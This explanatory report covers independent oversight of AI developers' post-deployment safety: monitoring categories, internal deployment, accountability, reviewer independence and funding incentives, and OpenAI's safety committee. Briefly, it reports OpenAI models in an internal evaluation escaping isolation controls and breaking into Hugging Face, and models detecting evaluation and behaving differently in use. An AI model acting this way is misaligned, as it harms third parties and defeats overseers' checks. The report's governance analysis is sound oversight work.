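# Independent oversight bodies for AI developers' post-deployment safety

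## What is reviewed after an AI system is in use, and who reviews it?

In independent oversight, people outside an AI developer examine how it keeps its AI systems safe. A developer here is a company that trains and offers advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A review body is any group that examines a developer's safety and reports on it, including a research group under contract or a government regulator. *Independent Oversight*, a short guide from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes the typical review board as a panel of experts with no conflicts of interest, but it also lists conflicts of interest and a shortage of qualified experts as the drawbacks.

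Post-deployment safety means preventing, detecting and correcting harm from an AI system once it is in use, including use inside the developer's own company. Outside reviewers have so far spent most of their effort on models that were about to go on sale.

### Why a test before release is not enough

Before releasing a model, a developer usually tests it with evaluations, which are sets of questions or staged scenarios that show what the model can do and whether it behaves badly. Depending on the results, the developer may add safeguards or postpone the release. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make such results informative about any setting other than the one tested.

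Part of the trouble is that models can give different outputs to the same input, but more of it comes from changes after the test. Some of these are changes in people's circumstances. TRENDS Research's *The Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a credit-scoring model trained on financial behaviour from before the COVID pandemic. After the pandemic, the model may still work as trained but misjudge borrowers because the economy has changed. Developers also change the system by training it further on new data, adjusting its settings or issuing an update, and a hospital or bank that has built the model into its own work may not notice the change.

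Safeguards can change too. A developer may train a model to refuse harmful requests and add filters for the public, then run a version without those limits for its own researchers. Tests of the public version are poor evidence about the internal one. A model's tools can also change. A model that could only write text when evaluators tested it may later search the web, run code or call on other models. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford University who works on evaluations, told NPR that widening a test from a model to a whole system, and then to several interacting agents, adds sources of variation at each step.

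OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that can work on its own for long periods. During limited use by staff, the model failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one alone, and then restored limited access. This is good evidence for watching systems in use, but weaker evidence that the repair worked, since OpenAI tried the new safeguards on a small set of replayed cases and itself reported that whatever they missed was minor. The company mentions no outside reviewer at any step.

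Some harms are spread too thinly for any test to find. If a chatbot gives slightly worse advice to one group of users than to another, no single conversation looks wrong, and the pattern appears only when someone compares many thousands of them. Incident reports do not help much, because no individual has an incident to report. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) list this difficulty among others in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a paper for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's standards centre for AI.

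### What there is to monitor, and what gets in the way

CAISI held three workshops in April and May 2025, the largest with 157 attendees, and reviewed 87 papers. From this material Rao and colleagues derived six kinds of monitoring:

- Functionality monitoring checks whether the system still works as intended.
- Operational monitoring checks whether the infrastructure beneath it gives steady service.
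- Human factors monitoring looks at how people and the system affect one another, for instance whether a chatbot tells users what they already believe.
- Security monitoring looks for openings to attack and misuse.
- Compliance monitoring looks for departures from laws, standards and guidelines.
- Large-scale impacts monitoring looks for wide effects on human welfare.

Operational and compliance monitoring made up a smaller share of both the workshop comments and the literature. The limited attention to compliance matters for oversight because a reviewer needs firm criteria to check a company against. One attendee said that companies often do this monitoring internally, and asked how anyone could trust it "when there are many compliance failures".

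Attendees commonly complained about the lack of agreed methods. They said they had no standards to monitor against and often did not know what to measure. Databases of AI incidents exist, but each applies its own criteria, and attendees thought incident monitoring depended too much on news coverage.

Limited access to information is another obstacle. A developer often does not know how its customers use a model unless they monitor that use and report what they find. Activity logs may contain personal data that the developer cannot lawfully share without consent, and its privacy promises to business customers may also prevent disclosure. A developer can therefore have legitimate reasons to refuse an outside reviewer's request for logs, and the reviewer will find it hard to tell such a refusal from an evasive one. Some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, so they may behave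 differently in use.

Attendees saw little reason for a company to report its own incidents, and they described monitoring as expensive, especially when a human has to check the results. One attendee remarked that open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, are "impossible to retract". Even if a reviewer establishes that such a model is dangerous, nobody may be able to withdraw it.

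CAISI collected practitioners' concerns but did not measure how often monitoring fails. Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes, and the speakers are anonymous. TRENDS Research cites a 2025 survey in which fewer than half of organisations actively monitored the AI systems they had in use for accuracy, drift and misuse. Only nine percent of small companies did. These figures describe organisations that use AI, though, and provide little information about the developers of the most advanced models.

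In 2026 the Trump administration announced that it intended to have CAISI test the most advanced models before release. Data & Society's *Our Statement on the White House’s New Approach to AI Oversight* pointed out that CAISI, in its own report, had called monitoring after release a crucial practice. The research institute objected to intervening at only one point, in a laboratory.

### Use inside the company

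Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, often before public release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and Pistillo (2025) argued that developers will first use their most advanced systems internally, and that governance of this stage appeared to be absent.

AI systems used inside a company can have fewer restrictions and more access than the versions released to the public. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions of a model, which comply with any request. An internal research system may also be able to read private code, write new code and start the training of other models, whereas a public chatbot cannot run code on the company's servers. Its users can change its instructions and connections in ways that customers cannot, so there may never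 be a fixed version to assess.

Public AI products generate complaints, press coverage and independent research whether or not the developer cooperates, but outsiders know little about a developer's internal systems beyond what it chooses to disclose. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site, and with medicines, where companies submit their trial protocols before testing begins. They rely on legal texts and company disclosures, so they cannot show how often internal use goes wrong, which they think outsiders are unable to learn.

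Several major incidents of 2026 arose in training or testing, before the developer had deployed the model in the ordinary sense. In July, OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model was the main driver of the incident, and the models were running with reduced safeguards. In an update on the incident, OpenAI (2026) described the research model as a prototype it had never intended for the public.

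Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) concludes that tests on the final version of a model could not have caught such an incident. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion because it is preparing to offer the closer kind of review it recommends, but the timing supports the conclusion. OpenAI itself has accepted, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities.

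"Post-deployment" therefore has no clear starting point. A model being tested with tools and internet access can harm a third party just as a released product can. A review body whose mandate began at release would have had no authority to review the Hugging Face case.

### What it means to hold a developer to account

At one of the CAISI workshops, an attendee asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Monitoring produces information, but does not settle what obliges a developer to answer for it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had European public institutions in mind, but his definition also fits a company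 fairly well.

Suppose a pharmacy chain uses a developer's chatbot to answer questions about medicines, and after the developer updates the model, the chatbot begins to recommend doses that are too high. If the developer posts a notice about the fault on its website, it has been transparent but not yet accountable in Bovens's sense, because no particular forum is in a position to examine the explanation. If the developer owed an account to a review body, it would have to hand over its test results and explain why it released the update. The reviewers could ask why no test covered dosage and find the answer inadequate. The developer may then face consequences, such as an order to withdraw the update or a published finding that leads the pharmacy chain to drop the product.

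Some scholars leave that last step out of the definition, holding that reporting, justification and debate are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only supplying information. But he avoids the word "sanctions" because an ombudsman who cannot punish can still be very effective in obtaining redress. Consequences can include bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them.

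This broad test covers many reviewers of AI systems who cannot order a developer to do anything. An evaluator who is free to publish meets it, because publication can hurt a developer's reputation. If the developer can remove the damaging passages first, its reputation suffers much less, even if the evaluator has asked every question and reached a judgement.

The word "obligation" is harder to apply. Bovens allows that an actor may impose the obligation on itself, as in a voluntary audit, but he also says the actor must not be free to give whatever account it likes. A developer that invites reviewers but can dismiss them at will meets the first description and may not meet the second. It seems fair to call the arrangement accountability as long as the developer would face some consequence for ending it.

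The pharmacy case also shows what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. The chain may blame the developer's update, and the developer may blame the chain's settings. Forums often hold the organisation as a whole responsible and leave it to work out who inside did what. That works less well when several companies are involved, as they usually are once a model is in use.

### The kinds of review body

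The table gives the usual form of each kind of body. Particular bodies depart from it.

| Kind of body | Who creates it | Who pays | How it gets information | Can it compel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company committee | The developer's directors or managers | The developer | From staff and internal records | Only as far as the directors allow |
| Company-funded board | The developer, by charter or trust | The developer, sometimes through a trust | From what its charter entitles it to see and what the company sends | Only on matters that the charter lists |
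| Embedded evaluator | An outside organisation, admitted by agreement | Unsettled in October 2026 | Through access close to an employee's | No, though it may report within the agreement's terms |
| Industry body | Several companies together | Mostly its members | From what members agree to share | Rarely, beyond expelling a member |
| Government institute | A government department | Taxpayers | Mostly by voluntary agreement with developers | Usually not |
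| Regulator | A legislature | Taxpayers, or fees on the industry | From reports that the law requires and its own demands | Yes, within the law's scope |
| Incident investigation board | A legislature, in fields such as aviation | Mostly taxpayers | From evidence that it gathers after an accident | Often evidence, but seldom changes |

The embedded evaluator is the newest of these. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes giving an assessor employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, which would let the assessor study both the model and how the company uses and controls it. Several developers and the White House took up the idea in September 2026 but did not settle how to fund it, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

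An oversight body may be able to compel an organisation to hand over evidence, to carry out the body's decisions, or both. Investigation boards like those in aviation can demand evidence but usually only recommend changes. The power to make binding decisions is rarer. Regulators normally have it, and a company-funded board may have it over a short list of matters.

Bovens classifies obligations differently from the table, by the forum's power over the actor. A relationship is vertical if the forum has formal power over the actor, as a regulator has over a company, and horizontal if the actor gives its account voluntarily. Diagonal relationships fall between the two. In these, an audit office or ombudsman has few powers of its own but reports to a minister or parliament that has them. A government AI institute differs from these otherwise similar bodies because the private developers it reviews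 do not already answer to the minister, as the agencies Bovens describes do. Its reports therefore carry weight only if the government has a law or contract it can use to act on them.

Even in a vertical relationship, reviewers need to know what to ask about. Kwon and Casper give the example of a proposed US law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which officials could request a developer's code, data and model weights. The officials would first have to know which company to investigate, and they would have no sign that a system exists if its developer uses it only internally.

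## What makes a reviewer independent, and does it matter who pays?

In September 2026, executives of six AI companies pledged at the White House to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR reported. A reviewer can be independent of a company in one respect and depend on it in another, so anyone checking a claim of independence has to examine each respect separately. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, took no payment for assessing Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic could still review and edit the published summary, although METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

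### Six parts to check

Anyone who controls a reviewer's appointment and dismissal can choose someone sympathetic or end an awkward inquiry. Readers can therefore check for a written rule on who selects reviewers, how long they serve and what they can be dismissed for. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Governments can hold the same power. UN member states appointed the forty members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from the Secretary-General's shortlist. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue that such a panel needs to be independent of states as well as industry.

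A reviewer's independence depends on who can stop its funding as well as who provides it. A company that renews a reviewer's contract every year can threaten to stop paying, which it could not do if it had paid four years of fees in advance. Outsiders therefore need to know more than the funder's name. The UN panel named its donors, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but Tucker and colleagues found no amounts, conditions or declarations of the members' own interests. They add that these gaps are not evidence of capture, in which a reviewer comes to serve the organisation it reviews.

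A company can let a reviewer reach any conclusion and still choose which risks, systems and incidents the reviewer examines and when the review is complete. METR's summary on Claude Opus 5.5 dealt with whether the model could speed up AI research, and METR stated that it did not cover whether the model keeps to its intended goals. It would be a mistake to read the summary as a general verdict on safety, however independent METR was.

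A reviewer without access to a company's systems has to rely on what the company hands over, even if no money passes between them. Tucker and colleagues see this weakness in the UN panel's first report. The panel warns that developers carry out many safety assessments themselves, but its own claims about what AI can do rely heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them.

A right to approve a reviewer's text, delay it or have passages removed can undo all the other safeguards of its independence. Governments hold an unusually strong form of this right over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose Summary for Policymakers they approve line by line.

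Finally, a reviewer may stand to gain more from its other business with the company than from the review. In the early 2000s, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, an energy company it also audited, and ignored signs of fraud there. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, see similar risks for AI assessors. Some of the assessors' staff come from AI companies and may hold shares they cannot yet sell. Others may hope for a job at a company they are assessing.

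### The evaluators' open letter

On 18 September 2026 more than a hundred researchers and heads of organisations put their names to AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on embedded evaluators. The Forum is an association of twelve research organisations. The signatories, who include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed in a personal capacity. They set five minimum conditions:

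- Independence. Developers should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant commercial business with it, or give it any reward that depends on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses its conflicts of interest.
- Different viewpoints. A developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
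- Transparency. Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and speak to the company's board without a filter. The developer may ask for redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
- Protection from retaliation. Evaluators need protection against retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that they can count on even after an unflattering report.
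- Access. Evaluators should see what the company's own highly privileged employees see, except for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

Under these conditions a developer may still choose and pay its evaluator. The letter bars only payment that depends on the findings, so a flat yearly fee is acceptable. Only the demand for lasting funding directly addresses the case where a developer pays the fee in full, dislikes the report and does not renew the contract.

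Almost immediately, Anthropic chose an evaluator that may not meet the condition on other business. It named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, although the two companies already run a joint business group under a partnership from December 2025, as Tom's Guide reported. The letter doesn't define "significant" business, but the term would probably cover a joint business group.

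### The test and term sheet in "Who Can Say No?"

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that an evaluator is too weak even with good access. They want every developer to answer three questions in public. Who inside the company can say no to a decision, and who answers for saying yes? Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? An adequate answer contains a named person, a date, a number and a stop that somebody has used or tested, or an honest statement that nobody has.

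One proposal for the outside check is a supervisor, an independent team inside each developer with employee-level access, its own funding and authority to halt a short list of actions. These might include starting a training run above a stated size or releasing a model above a stated level of capability. The proposal is modelled on bank supervision. A bank cannot stop its supervisor's pay, and the supervisor can move from questions to warnings to orders, and can eventually freeze a product. An evaluator who has only a desk in the developer's building and a right to publish lacks both this financial protection and these powers.

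Their test of independence is "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". They apply it to arrangements that look sound but have weaknesses. Exceptions to the supervisor's access may grow until they cover the parts that matter, or the list of triggers may be too narrow for the stop ever to apply. If the developer decides who works on the team and can end the contract, they regard the team as captured, whatever its formal status.

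The term sheet at the end of the paper describes another body, which would judge the developers' answers and publish its reasons but could not stop anything. It would have five to seven members, none from a developer or investment fund that the body judges. They would serve fixed three-year terms, and only a majority of the other members could remove one. Developers and large investors would pay a levy into a common account held at arm's length, with no contributor providing more than 20 percent, and two years of funding would have to be in place before the first judgement. The organisation concerned would see each judgement before publication, and the body would print its reply unchanged beside the judgement.

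These terms are stricter than the open letter's on removal and money, but they don't specify who picks the first members. The 20 percent cap also requires at least five contributors, so if only two or three developers joined, investors would have to supply the rest of the money.

Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a contract is weakest when it is most needed, because a developer facing a costly stop can withdraw or move its work abroad. They think lasting supervision will need legislation. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. The paper cites fifty older institutions, from football referees to bank supervisors, to illustrate the proposal, but does not present them as proof that the design works.

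### What an adverse report can cost

The figures in this example are invented. An auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer, and the work could continue for up to four more years. Each year there is a 90 percent chance that the developer renews the contract. The auditor has found a serious fault and is deciding whether to report it. An adverse report would cut the chance of the next renewal to 40 percent, but the chance would return to 90 percent after that.

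| Further year | Chance of still having the contract after a mild report | Chance after an adverse report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% |
| 2 | 81% | 36% |
| 3 | 72.9% | 32.4% |
| 4 | 65.6% | 29.2% |
| Expected fees over the four years | about $6.2 million | about $2.8 million |

The expected fees are the sum of the four chances multiplied by $2 million. The adverse report costs the auditor about $3.4 million in expected fees. The pressure comes entirely from the developer's freedom not to renew. Nobody has offered a bribe, and this year's fee is the same whatever the auditor writes, so the arrangement would satisfy a rule against payment that depends on findings.

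Random assignment removes the financial cost of an honest report, although the auditor earns less from this developer than before. If an outside authority draws the auditor by lot each year from four qualified firms, the auditor has a 25 percent chance of the work every year, whatever it has reported. That chance is worth an expected $2 million over the four years.

Pooling fees protects a reviewer's independence only if the fund's administrators also decide on renewal. If they do so without considering whether a report was welcome, the chance of renewal stays at 90 percent and the cost is zero. But if all developers pay into a fund and each still picks its own auditor, the probabilities in the table and the $3.4 million cost stay the same.

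If the developer cannot end the auditor's four-year term early, the auditor is guaranteed $8 million regardless of what it reports. The pressure to please the developer returns towards the end of the term if the developer can reappoint the auditor, so the term should not be renewable. None of these remedies stops the developer from punishing the auditor by withdrawing other business, such as $20 million of consulting a year.

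### The experiment in Gujarat

The example assumes that auditors respond to such incentives. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India, to test this. Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's air and water, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

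This system already had safeguards. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports. Even so, auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost around 40,000 rupees, but plants that disclosed a payment had paid about 24,000 on average, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

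All 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat took part in the experiment, which covered the audits of 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and moved the other 233, selected at random, to a new one with four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
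- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits, called back-checks, to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. Half of these visits took place within ten days of the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. Auditors whose readings agreed best with the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate received 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. Auditors had reported that 93 percent of these plants met the legal limit for dust and soot in boiler smoke, and 73 percent of their readings were just below it. The colleges found that 59 percent of their own readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as compliant.

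The new system reduced such false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms reported higher pollution at the plants that had neither chosen nor paid them, so the drop does not seem to be due to better pay attracting better auditors.

Plants also polluted less under the new system. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system, a modest fall relative to the usual spread of readings. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They faced the greatest risk from accurate reports because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

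The experiment does not show that the source of the money matters by itself, because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and could not separate their effects. Other evidence suggested that paying auditors for accuracy helped. They expect each change to be weak alone. Higher pay without back-checks would leave room for side payments. Even with back-checks, auditors who were not randomly assigned would still want a reputation for leniency so that plants would hire them again. Some false reporting also continued after the reform, when 39 percent of the auditors' readings for dust and soot were just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

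### What carries over to AI developers

A developer that selects, pays and can replace its reviewer is in the same position as a plant under Gujarat's old system, and even reviewers who seem careful and honest may respond to that incentive. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI audits, lists rules that an oversight board might impose, including mandatory rotation of auditors, discipline for those who break the standards, and a ban on selling other services to the audited company. Gujarat had rotation and the threat of decertification, but false reports were still common. The paper also proposes that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or pay it from a central fund, which is closer to what worked in Gujarat.

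Back-checks are harder to apply to AI. In Gujarat a second team could take a fresh sample from the same outlet, with the same equipment, and compare it with a legal limit in milligrams. AI evaluators have few agreed measures, and two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its users. A developer could let a second team repeat a random fifth of the first team's tests on the same version of the model. This would expose invented results, but it would not show whether the first team had avoided tests that were likely to find problems.

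The developer also controls most of the evidence about its internal systems. OpenAI admitted four groups in November 2026, including Apollo Research. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo may not publish information based on employee discussions unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Changing who pays Apollo would not alter that restriction.

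Random assignment requires interchangeable reviewers. In the first year of the Gujarat study, 42 audit firms were working, and more auditors wanted to join the new scheme than it had plants for them to audit. In AI, however, most expertise on the safety of the most advanced models is inside the companies that build them, as a commentary in Fortune (2026) observed. Developers fear that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, and one measure under discussion would bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would shrink the pool of evaluators further and make each one more dependent on a single developer.

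Gujarat's plants also faced a regulator that could fine them or shut them down. Accurate reports on an AI developer may change little if no one can act on them, so the fall in pollution is a weaker guide to what independent AI reviewers could achieve than the fall in false reports.

### The case for a reviewer with ties

A reviewer with no connection to a developer may know too little to be useful. It may not know which logs exist or recognise that a test was easy, and the developer has little reason to trust it with secrets. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept much of this. Even the supervisor they propose would depend on the developer for access and for help interpreting what it sees, and many of the people qualified to work there have worked for a developer or will. They propose declarations of interest, outside technical advice and a waiting period before anyone moves between the supervisor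 and a developer. These measures would reduce the dependence and make it visible, but would not end it.

Inspection can work even when industry pays for it. Koivula and Tlaie recount that, after a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than twenty entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers, and that it became the first of the TÜV inspection bodies. An inspector that also insures the boiler loses money by passing a bad one. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks let their own clearing house examine them, and it could suspend or expel a failing member. In both cases the businesses shared an inspector that none of them could replace alone.

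The organisations behind the open letter show how hard it is to find experts without ties. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) traced the money and careers that connect AI companies, charities in the effective altruism movement and the Forum's members. Page Hedley, who runs a member organisation called Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme of Longview Philanthropy, a charity. Bak-Coleman does not show that these connections changed any finding, and he says his concern is with the structure and how the public will see it.

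He borrows a useful test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy. Staff describe every potential conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read the description would trust the assessment materially less. The test allows for unavoidable ties, but the result depends on who imagines the reasonable person, and a reviewer is poorly placed to do that when judging its own conflicts.

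Defenders of paid review also argue that reputation keeps reviewers honest. In the invented example, the auditor protects $3.4 million by hiding the fault. Suppose exposure would cost it all its clients. If this developer is its only client, it has $6.2 million to lose, so concealment pays unless the chance of exposure is above roughly 56 percent. With five such clients, it has about $31 million to lose, and an 11 percent chance is enough to deter it. Reputation therefore works best when a reviewer has many clients and its mistakes are likely to come out. Many AI assessors are small, and Koivula and Tlaie warn that one may come to rely on regular contracts from a single company.

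The calculation also depends on clients punishing leniency, but in Gujarat a lenient auditor was more attractive to the next plant. A reputation for accuracy helps an auditor win business only if the people who want accuracy influence who gets hired.

Credit rating agencies are a good test of this argument. They grade how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower usually pays for the grade, and investors rely on it. The agencies have many clients, and defaults eventually expose bad ratings, so reputation should discipline them better than it would an AI evaluator. Two 2011 studies summarised by Duflo and colleagues suggest that reputation was not enough.

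Griffin and Tang studied one credit rating agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of loans sold to investors. The team that monitored the ratings judged these products more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the differences between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. The agency therefore had the skill to rate these products more accurately than it did.

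Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. That agency might also see confidential information, which could explain some of the disagreement but less easily explains why the gap grew with the business at stake. Both studies are evidence against relying on reputation as the main safeguard when a developer selects and pays its reviewer, though neither shows that reputation has no effect.

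In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with rating agencies that required borrowers to pay in advance, so they could no longer withhold the fee after seeing an unwelcome rating. The Dodd-Frank financial reform later restricted the other services that agencies could sell to the companies they rated. But in 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

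## Can a body that the company created overrule it?

A developer that sets up its own review body decides what that body may do, and can make its decisions binding on the company. A committee at OpenAI can hold back a model, a trust at Anthropic elects most of the company's directors, and a board that Meta founded rules on individual posts on Facebook and Instagram. All three bodies need some cooperation from the people they are supposed to restrain, and events at OpenAI in 2023 showed how much that cooperation can matter.

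### The failed removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. By 2023 it had a for-profit arm that built and sold ChatGPT, but the nonprofit's board still controlled the organization and could dismiss the chief executive. That November, the board dismissed Sam Altman. The directors cited a "consistent pattern of lying" and concerns about safety protocols, according to California Insider. Altman returned as chief executive five days later.

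In 2026, several of the people involved testified about those days in a court case that Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, brought against the company. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who removed Altman, said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year beforehand. Employees protested against the removal. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, testified that he offered to create an AI project for Altman, his colleague Greg Brockman and any staff who left with them.

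That offer meant the employees could leave together and carry on the same work elsewhere. If they had left, the directors would have kept full legal control of an organisation with few people in it. According to WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me’*, Helen Toner, an AI safety researcher who had helped to dismiss Altman, resigned from the board, and another director, Adam D'Angelo, was still on it in 2026.

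The board had the formal power to dismiss Altman, and no court overturned its decision. But it could not uphold the dismissal when employees could quit and an investor was ready to hire them.

The dispute is an imperfect test of a safety body because it was about a chief executive the staff wanted to keep. Staff may well accept a committee's decision to delay one model by three weeks, which affects them much less. A narrow power can therefore be easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive. OpenAI's next safeguard, six months later, was narrow and at first only advisory.

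### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

On 28 May 2024 OpenAI's board formed a Safety and Security Committee led by four directors: Bret Taylor as chair, D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman, and Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Five of the company's technical and policy leaders also joined, including the head of its Preparedness team. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and its first task was a 90-day review of the company's safety processes. Altman would help review work he was responsible for as chief executive, and then receive the review as a director. Fortune (2024) predicted that his role would attract scrutiny.

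Pressure on OpenAI grew over the summer. Current and former employees published an open letter about the technology's risks, and five US senators wrote to Altman with questions about safety, as Davies reports in *OpenAI's safety group to become 'independent' oversight board without Sam Altman*.

In September 2024, after the 90-day review, OpenAI turned the group into what it called an independent board oversight committee. Altman left it. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee and the full board would oversee model launches and could delay a release until the company had dealt with their safety concerns. Company leaders would brief the committee on test results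 before major releases, and it would also receive reports on post-deployment monitoring. In February 2025, OpenAI repeated the promise about delays in an update on its voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025).

Up to this point, the committee's authority rested on a decision by OpenAI's own board, which could have reversed it. OpenAI then proposed a reorganisation that would have removed the nonprofit from oversight of the business. After pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it agreed to leave the nonprofit in control and to put the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

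Both officials let the plan go ahead in October 2025 on conditions, which they set out in Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The main ones for the committee are these:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair may not be a director of the company.
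- It can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- A contract between the nonprofit and the company gives the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information that the directors regularly receive.
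- On questions of safety and security, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must disregard the financial interests of stockholders.
- The company must provide the staff and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, without charge. If the two disagree about what is needed, the nonprofit's board decides.
- Within a year, at least one director besides the chair must serve only on the nonprofit's board.

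It is now harder for OpenAI to weaken the committee. Neither side can end the California agreement alone, and the Superior Court in San Francisco settles disputes about it. But before a material change to the committee's authority, the agreement expressly requires only that the nonprofit tell the attorney general. He has no express veto, though he could argue in court that the power to halt releases was a condition of the deal.

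Some critics thought the conditions did not address the problem. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business.

### The committee's two formal delays

Kolter supplied some evidence as a witness in Musk's case in May 2026. He said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to live coverage of the trial (Lopatto and Field, 2026). According to the transcript, he added that the committee's frequent requests for more information before its final review had also delayed models. He also said that the company had not pushed back.

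Not For Private Gain (2026), an assessment by lawyers at two advocacy groups of how well OpenAI has kept the conditions, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging. Kolter's sworn statement is good evidence that a company's own committee has delayed its products. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long, or over what concern, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have waited anyway. If nobody pushed back, the committee has also not yet had to delay a model that a chief executive was determined to release, which would be the closest equivalent to the test of 2023.

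The committee's power to halt a release is of little use if its members do not know that something is wrong. They are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to support them, although it had hired people to make grants. Asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had safety research staff, Taylor called it a grantmaking organisation and said the company was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety. About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to Kolter, but they answer to the company's managers. The committee therefore depends on briefings from the people whose decisions it reviews.

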